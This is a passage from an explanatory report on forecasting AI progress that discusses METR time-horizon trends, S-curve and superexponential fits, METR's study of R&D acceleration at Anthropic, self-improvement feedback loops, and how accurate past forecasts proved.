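METR can restore precision by adding longer tasks, but they are expensive. Lee reports that METR pays testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost nearly $1 million, even if every tester finished. Recruiting testers may be harder than paying them, since few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to take a test. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that benchmarks in general are getting more expensive to build, because each new one has to be harder than the last.

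The faster models improve, the sooner each test suite becomes too easy to measure them. A suite that measures horizons ten times longer than the last one stays useful for about two years if the horizon doubles every seven months, but only one year if it doubles every 3.6 months. Early in 2026, a METR staff member guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that agents would reach a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, and doubted that METR could make enough new tasks of the same kind to measure it.

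Estimating how long tasks take is much cheaper than timing people doing them, and developers can use work their own staff already do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, uses its researchers' tasks. But an estimate for a month-long project is harder to check than one for an afternoon's work, and the longest tasks most affect the newest models' horizons.

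## Will the trend continue, flatten or speed up?

METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. No exponential trend lasts forever, but this helps little in forecasting the next few years, because an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it is well on its way to its ceiling. Data that fit an exponential can also fit a curve that grows faster than exponentially.

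### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

Suppose the time horizon starts at one minute and at first doubles every period. A logistic curve with ceiling K then follows

y = K/(1 + (K − 1)/2^t)

where y is the horizon in minutes and t is the number of periods. The table compares a ceiling of 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, with one of 100,000 minutes, or about ten months of full-time work.

| Periods | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | No ceiling |
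|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 255 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 804 | 3,935 | 4,096 |
| 14 | 943 | 14,077 | 16,384 |

One ceiling is a hundred times higher than the other, but after six periods the horizons differ by only 6 percent. METR's choice of tasks alone can change a horizon by a factor of two, and the curves don't differ by that much until the tenth period, when the lower one is already halfway to its ceiling.

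This follows because a logistic curve that has reached a fraction y/K of its ceiling lies below the matching exponential by that same fraction. It is 10 percent below at a tenth of the ceiling and 50 percent below at half. Measuring many models makes a bend easier to detect because random errors partly cancel out, but a shared error in the lengths of the longest tasks can still create a bend or hide one.

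### The Wharton forecast

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that the trend had already begun to flatten. They used the 15 models that were among the best when released, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per month starts to fall, was 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve, but placed the inflection point far in the future.

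A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's original estimates were 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. The fitted curve therefore implied a ceiling of no more than about four hours.

Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but warned that the two figures are not directly comparable. The S-curve has an advantage on this measure because they fitted it to minimize squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. A 10 percent error on GPT-5's horizon adds about 190 to the sum of squared errors in minutes, while a tenfold error on GPT-2's two-second horizon adds about 0.1. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. It also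 doesn't test either curve on models left out of the fit.

They also offered a reason to expect flattening. Their second model treats capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning that developers train into it, each following its own S-curve. If each doubles performance every year, capability grows fourfold a year. When one levels off, growth drops to twofold, and when both do, it stops. Steady exponential growth therefore requires new technologies to arrive as old ones level off. Fitted to METR's data, this model put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026.

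The next leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out the same month and was far above the simple S-curve. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Part of the gap came from METR's switch to a new task suite, which had raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Raising the curve's ceiling by 55 percent gives about six hours, which is within Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours, so that result alone didn't rule out the S-curve. But in May, Claude Mythos Preview exceeded 16 hours, the longest horizon METR trusted its suite to measure, and in November Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

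Ge and colleagues said that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that they were not making a rigorous forecast, only trying to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. That modest claim still holds, but the results since February do not support the bolder title of the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The idea of multiplying technologies is harder to test, because if a new method arrived in time to keep the trend going, that would fit the theory equally well.

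### A rule for trends of unknown cause

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander ranks the Wharton forecast first among failed predictions of flattening, ahead of yearly forecasts that growth in solar power was about to level off and United Nations projections that the fall in birth rates would soon slow. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends. The record for aircraft speed rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. But he objects to assuming that a trend must end just when someone examines it.

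These examples show that forecasters can predict the end of a trend too early, but not how often they do. Alexander chose them because the forecasts failed, and one could also easily list trends that people expected to last longer than they did.

Alexander's preferred method is to understand what drives a trend. Where nobody does, he suggests a rule known as Lindy's Law, by which a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that we have probably not arrived at a special moment in the trend's life. Suppose the share of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted a years will end within the next x years only if that share is greater than a/(a + x). The chance of this is

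1 − a/(a + x)

Counting from 2019, AI's current trend has lasted seven years. The chance that it ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent. The chance that it ends within seven more is 1 − 7/14, or 50 percent, so the median remaining time is seven years. The average remaining time is infinite under this formula because very long trends weigh so heavily in it.

The result depends on when the trend began, and there are several reasonable choices.

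| Trend | Years so far | Chance it ends within two years | Chance it lasts ten more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold yearly growth in training compute, since 2010 | 16 | 11% | 62% |
| Improvement in language models, since 2019 | 7 | 22% | 41% |
| Progress with reasoning models, since September 2024 | 2.2 | 48% | 18% |
| Anthropic's faster progress, since October 2025 | 1.1 | 65% | 10% |

Forecasters can choose the start date that supports the forecast they favor, since an earlier start implies that the trend will last longer. The rule also can't be used to predict whether progress will slow down or speed up when the trend ends.

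In the first row, the rule ignores a known limit. It gives a 62 percent chance that compute will keep growing fourfold a year until 2036, but paying for that growth would take all of world output by 2031 if chips improve at their recent rate. Alexander recommends the rule only for cases of real ignorance, and AI is only partly such a case, because people know a good deal about chips and power but much less about how long researchers will keep finding better methods. The rule is mainly useful for answering someone who expects AI progress to flatten next year but can't give a reason.

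### Faster than exponential growth

A trend can also break upwards. If each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before, growth is superexponential, and the horizon can reach any length within a limited time. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10 percent less, then all the doublings together take

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

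The formula gives an infinite horizon after 40 months. An infinite horizon makes sense if the horizon measures success relative to people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR requires the same success rate at every task length, although people also fail more often on longer tasks. If the horizon were the length up to which a model succeeds as often as people do, it would become infinite as soon as the model matched people at every length. By that measure, the post forecasts that models will reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. METR plays down its data on human success rates because its testers had little incentive to finish the long tasks.

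The table shows how long it would take to go from a 12-hour horizon to three longer ones, if the first doubling takes four months. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Each doubling takes | One month of work | One year of work | 100 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 17 months | 41 months | 112 months |
| The same time | 15 months | 30 months | 56 months |
| 10% less than the last | 13 months | 22 months | 31 months |
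| 20% less than the last | 11 months | 16 months | 19 months |

The assumption moves the date by half a year for month-long tasks, and by almost eight years for hundred-year tasks, which stand here for projects too large for any one person. Forecasters who accept all the same measurements can therefore make very different predictions for the 2030s.

METR's data are not precise enough to show which row is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refits them and gets a doubling time of 4.3 months if growth is exponential, with a 95 percent interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Cutting the doubling time by 10 percent three times would take it from the top of that interval to the bottom. According to the post, the interval is also too narrow, because the fit treats the human completion times as exactly known.

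Other measures do show that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability, including a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date), and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. But a straight line would also predict worse than other curves if progress had sped up only once, when reasoning models arrived, so the result is better evidence that progress sped up than that it will keep speeding up.

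The strongest argument for continued acceleration is that if AI does a growing share of AI research, each generation of models could help produce the next one sooner. Outsiders can see little of this work, so the best evidence comes from a study inside one company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether progress there had accelerated and how much of the change was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and records of how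 efficient the company's training methods had become.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

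Unreleased models strongly affect this result. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks the report confirms what the companies had been saying for months.

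According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. One explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's scores before October 2025 were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The 1.4 figure is probably safer for forecasting the whole industry, since it includes competitors' models.

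METR thinks AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but stresses that this is a guess. If the speed of progress has doubled, an 80 percent share means that progress would have been 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Much of the evidence about AI's share comes from the people who use it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they gave half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. The estimates came from interviews and informal Slack polls. Even if they are right, output per person can rise much faster than a company's progress, because research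 also depends on experiments that take time and chips.

Another clue is how much code AI developers produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, under each of several standard economic models, this implies a researcher's total output more than doubled. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when a model writes most of it. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

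### What Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check most of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR says in the published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also turned down a few requests for data. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

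The redacted evidence is not necessarily weak. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether its conclusions depended on it, so Anthropic could not quietly delete an inconvenient finding. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own team disagreed. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on how much of the speed-up AI caused, which is the question where judgment matters most.

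METR says its estimate may be too low if some growth rates have risen further very recently, or if the index understates gains in real-world impact. It says the estimate may be too high if causes other than AI mattered more than it thinks. According to AP, the speed-up may apply only to tasks that a computer or another model can grade, and not to "messy" work whose goal is harder to define.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company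 that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In a stock-market filing in early November, Anthropic said only that it might imminently meet the acceleration threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's study that it already had. Anthropic said in an updated filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

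### Spending and one-time gains

*Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports two objections from sceptics. The first is that the redactions leave the study without enough rigour. The second is that Anthropic's spending on computing appears to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities, which could explain the faster progress.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue pays for more compute, so progress could speed up even if AI does no research.

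Suppose that effective compute had been growing twelvefold a year, fourfold from more chips and threefold from better methods, and that the index rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles. For progress to be 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow 12^1.9, or about 112-fold, a year. If methods still contributed threefold, training compute would have to grow about 37-fold a year instead of fourfold. METR looked at the figures for training compute and ruled out this kind of change.

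By the same arithmetic, METR's preferred explanation also requires much faster progress in methods. If training compute still grows fourfold a year, methods must now contribute a 28-fold gain each year instead of a threefold one. METR itself thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because it expected diminishing returns. Either AI has made researchers much more effective, or the same increase in effective compute now raises the index more than it used to. The second could happen if developers have found a kind of training that is especially good at raising scores on well-specified tasks.

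Spending may still explain part of the speed-up, because money also buys chips for experiments and for running the AI agents that help researchers. In that case, AI and spending both contributed, and the faster pace may last only as long as the research budget keeps growing.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, is the obvious candidate for a one-time gain. It used to take up a small part of training compute, so developers could increase the compute used for it much faster than the total. If its share rises from 1 to 50 percent in two years while total training compute grows fourfold a year, the compute used for reinforcement learning grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

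*METR Time Horizons* makes a similar argument. It notes that both time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index began to grow about twice as fast in 2024, and sketches a path on which horizons return to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. This slowdown has not happened, and the latest estimate of the doubling time is still 3.6 months. Either reinforcement learning has kept producing gains for longer than the paper's sketch assumed, or something else is now sustaining the faster growth.

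In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson adds that the measures may have become less meaningful because developers try to score well on them. He also doubts that gains concentrated in mathematics and programming would transform society quickly, even if they are real and accelerating.

The timing of the acceleration fits a mixture of causes. Reinforcement learning can explain much of the faster progress in 2024 and 2025, but it is less convincing as the sole cause of a further speed-up inside Anthropic in 2026, when it was no longer new. METR believes that AI's contribution to progress has grown. In that case, progress should stay fast even after reinforcement learning's share of compute stops rising, whereas the sceptics' view implies that it should slow again within a year or two.

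### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's study strong evidence that AI will soon automate all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then get faster and faster even with a fixed supply of chips.

The second conclusion depends on a loop with three stages:

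more capable models → more research labour → more total research effort → more capable models

Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, shows that the strength of a self-improvement loop depends on the product of its elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. Suppose 1 percent more capability adds 2 percent more research labour, 1 percent more labour adds 0.5 percent more research effort, and 1 percent more effort adds 0.6 percent more capability. The product is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. An initial capability gain of 1 percent then leads to further gains of 0.6 percent, 0.36 percent and so on, which shrink towards zero and bring the total, including the initial gain, to 2.5 percent. If the first elasticity were 4 instead of 2, the product would be 1.2, and each gain would be larger than the last.

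AI can therefore speed up research a good deal without causing a runaway process. In a rough calculation published two months before METR's study, Wu found that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but seemed to be getting stronger. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In the example, that would mean a product of 0.1 to 0.2, which turns a 1 percent gain into a total of only 1.1 to 1.25 percent. Naam calls for better data and accepts that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

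Davidson's view of the first stage changed most, because a moderate rise in capability had produced a large increase in useful research labour. The second stage also looked stronger. A doubling of progress while compute growth stayed on trend is strong evidence against the strict form of some economists' view that extra labour hardly helps unless compute for experiments also grows faster. But a shortage of compute could still appear later, when AI labour is far more plentiful than chips. Davidson adds that extra labour can't provide the larger training runs that scale-dependent methods need.

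Davidson sees only slight evidence of a stronger link in the third stage. If AI supplied most of the extra effort, more effort explains most of the extra progress, and the return on each unit of effort need not have changed. Anyone who doubts that AI contributed much has to conclude that effort has become more productive. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times as it received more information.

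Cotra finds that naively extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. A simple example shows why the date is so close. Suppose the pace of progress has just doubled, and doubles again each time models gain as much as they used to gain in two years. The next such gain takes one year, the one after it six months, then three months, and so on, so progress would become infinite within two years. If each further doubling of the pace instead requires twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes a year and progress never becomes infinite.

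One observed doubling is not enough to distinguish these two cases. A second would help, especially if it took much less time than the first. Davidson thinks both are still possible, and expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop never sustains itself.

### How often technologies have jumped

History gives some idea of how unusual a sudden break in the trend would be. In 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, published a survey of such breaks. It measured the size of each break in years of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten clear breaks of more than a century's progress on some measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per kilogram, and the first transatlantic telegraph, measured by the time it took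 to send a short message across the ocean.

So large jumps do happen, but they are rare among the many thousands of things people have improved over the centuries. The survey can't give an exact rate, because AI Impacts looked for jumps where it expected to find them. In several of the clearest cases, a new physical principle replaced an old one. Nuclear weapons get their energy from atomic nuclei instead of chemical reactions, and the telegraph sent messages as electrical signals instead of carrying them by ship.

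The acceleration at Anthropic is a different kind of event. Making two years of progress in one year puts the company one year ahead of its earlier trend, and it did so through a series of models rather than one invention. The survey's scale also suits slow technologies better than AI, because ten years of progress at the rate METR measured from 2019 to 2025 would multiply the time horizon about 200,000-fold. Even the apparent leap to Claude Opus 4.6, when the time horizon doubled within two months, put that model only about five months ahead of METR's trend.

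## How accurate have past extrapolations been?

A forecaster can always find a curve that fits past data, so forecasts published before the results were known are a better test of accuracy. Most such forecasts of AI progress since 2020 were too low, sometimes by a very wide margin, though a few prominent ones from 2025 were too high.

### Scores at a given amount of compute

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used S-curves to relate GPT-3's benchmark scores to its loss, and two follow-ups checked these curves against newer models. In Finnveden's *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), the average score of Google's PaLM fell right on the curve. PaLM did better than predicted on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, and worse on question answering and completing passages.

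A year later, *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2023) added two more models. PaLM-2 was close to the trend, if a leaked report of its size was right. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 beat the forecast on grade-school science questions, fell short of it on two others and matched it on the fourth, so its average was again on trend.

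These forecasts passed an easy test. They predicted the score a given amount of training would produce, but not when anyone would pay for that training. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly solved, which left little room for error. Finnveden had expected two years of better methods to lift PaLM above the curve, so a result on the curve was arguably slightly disappointing.

### The surprise in mathematics

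Predicting scores by date proved much harder. In 2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on several benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The best score on MATH was then 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent in 2022, according to *AI's bewildering rate of change*, and 52 percent in 2025. The actual score in 2022 was 50.3 percent, according to a discussion of Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), which was close to the 52 percent they expected in 2025. They also expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44 to 57 percent by June 2022, but it reached 68 percent.

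Both results fell far outside the range the forecasters had thought likely, partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. One participant saw a 40 percent chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result, but thought the MATH result would very likely still have been above the range.

A trend line would have missed the jump on MATH too. The benchmark's creators found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would require better algorithms. Those arrived within a year, when researchers had models write out their reasoning and choose the most common of several answers. But on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering, progress was slower than the forecasters had predicted.

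A larger tournament in 2022 produced the same kind of surprise. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities they gave to what later happened:

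| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were not independent, because the same improvements in language models led to all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. The superforecasters made one large mistake about the pace of AI, which made their forecasts worse on every question.

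### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasts made around the start of 2025 did much better. AI Digest surveyed 421 people, mostly early-career and with some experience in AI, on what benchmark scores would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7. The median was also almost exactly right for RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research tasks. It was 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, about 13 too low for OSWorld, which tests ordinary computer use, and 20 too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges.

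The survey respondents were worse at forecasting AI's effects outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19 billion. They overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

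*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) made a more formal forecast. It tested six methods by fitting each to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Fitting scores directly to release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. The two best methods used a straight line to predict a measure of general ability from the release date, then an S-curve to predict the score from that measure. The error was 8.2 points when the measure summarized several benchmarks, and 9.5 points when it was the model's Elo rating, which is based on users' votes between pairs of answers. These error estimates are uncertain because they are based only on the few models that were among the best when released.

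Pimpale and colleagues chose the Elo method because ratings were available for almost all leading models. They predicted that the best agents would solve 87 percent of SWE-bench Verified by early 2026, or 85 percent in another passage of the paper. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9 percent, so the forecast was 4 to 6 points too high, well within the method's usual error. They had warned that the forecast might be too low because it ignored the growing use of test-time compute. They also predicted 54 or 55 percent for a model with a few basic tools and no special tuning. The 80.9 percent score does not test that forecast because it came from a better setup.

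### Time horizons, too fast and then too slow

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, first overestimated AI progress and later underestimated it. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 138 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 to 15 percent.

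Greenblatt then expected horizons to double about every 170 days for two years, reaching two weeks of work around the start of 2028. But by February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and METR's November estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The eight-hour horizon had arrived roughly six months later than first forecast, but horizons soon grew faster than the revised forecast predicted.

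On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. The best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to slightly under 20 hours by year-end. Cotra predicted a longer horizon because progress might have sped up. A few weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved at least once 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks, each of which would take a person more than eight hours.

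By May, Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon had passed 16 hours. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, they would reach about 80 hours in December. Starting from the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 would still give about 36 hours, so the forecast of 24 hours was almost certainly too low.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later. The whole team did not share a median of 2027, but most members still considered it one of the most likely years. The most likely year can come well before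 the median when a forecast has a long tail. In August 2026, for example, Lifland's median for a milestone in automated programming was January 2030, with a 10 percent chance that it would come after October 2070.

Progress has mostly been slower than the scenario predicted. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that it had been 70 to 90 percent as fast as predicted. An earlier grading, which Second Thoughts discusses, put the overall pace at 65 percent, but found that AI had sped up programmers' work by only 17 percent of the predicted amount. The two grades are not fully comparable, because the project dropped some older predictions from the later one. The project considers its prediction about public concern over AI its biggest error, since the survey it chose showed no increase. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026,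 which had apparently not happened.

Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. The scenario projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

Assessments of the AI 2027 scenario have changed over time. In November 2025, after Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the scenario had never had a sound basis. A year later, its authors calculated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later.

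| Date of forecast | Forecaster and method | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Finnveden, S-curve from loss to score | Average score for a given loss | PaLM and GPT-4 on trend |
| 2021 | Hypermind, judgment | MATH at 12.7% in June 2022 | 50.3% |
| 2021 | Hypermind, judgment | MMLU at 57% in June 2022 | 68% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters, judgment | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
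| Early 2025 | AI Digest survey, median answer | Cybench at 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| Early 2025 | AI Digest survey, median answer | SWE-bench Verified at 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, date to Elo to score | SWE-bench Verified at 85% or 87% by early 2026 | 80.9% |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*, scenario | Top AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
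| 2025 | Greenblatt, fast case | 8-hour horizon by August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt, adjusted trend | Horizon doubles every 170 days | About 110 days |
| January 2026 | Cotra, trend plus judgment | 24-hour horizon by end of 2026 | Over 16 hours by May |

### Which groups came closest

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. It found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and the advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

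Much of the comparison draws on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which FRI runs with more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Todd joined in August 2025 and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025, and it was 94 percent by September 2026. Most panelists expected the 80 percent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that length in April. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of the year, which may prove too high.

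FRI's own reports support ranking experts above superforecasters, but only on AI. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the four AI results an average probability of 24.6 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for superforecasters. Across all 38 settled questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than the public. Participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and experts' was 60 times.

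The Forecasting Research Institute also confirms that its panel's forecasts for difficult programming problems were low. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a quarter of superforecasters expected models to score at least 60 percent on the hard part of the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark by 2030. Todd gives a best score of 53 percent for the end of 2025. If both figures refer to the same problems, models had nearly reached 60 percent five years early.

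The claim that "almost everyone" underestimated progress is too strong. The median forecast for FrontierMath in the AI Digest survey was almost exactly right, and it came months before Todd's forecast, which proved much too low. Half of the survey's respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were already more optimistic than FRI's panel.

The case for trusting company leaders' forecasts is harder to check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the leaders' warnings about superintelligence, but this doesn't show that the leaders were right. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted AI that would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* That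 deadline is still a few months away. Leaders also have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, while other forecasters with inside information may decline to use it. One participant in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months early, according to a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*.

Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert on FRI's panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd reported in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, and that it had since solved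 hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had forecast a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

### When forecasters change the model

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. One of these is for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for this was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved it to November 2027.

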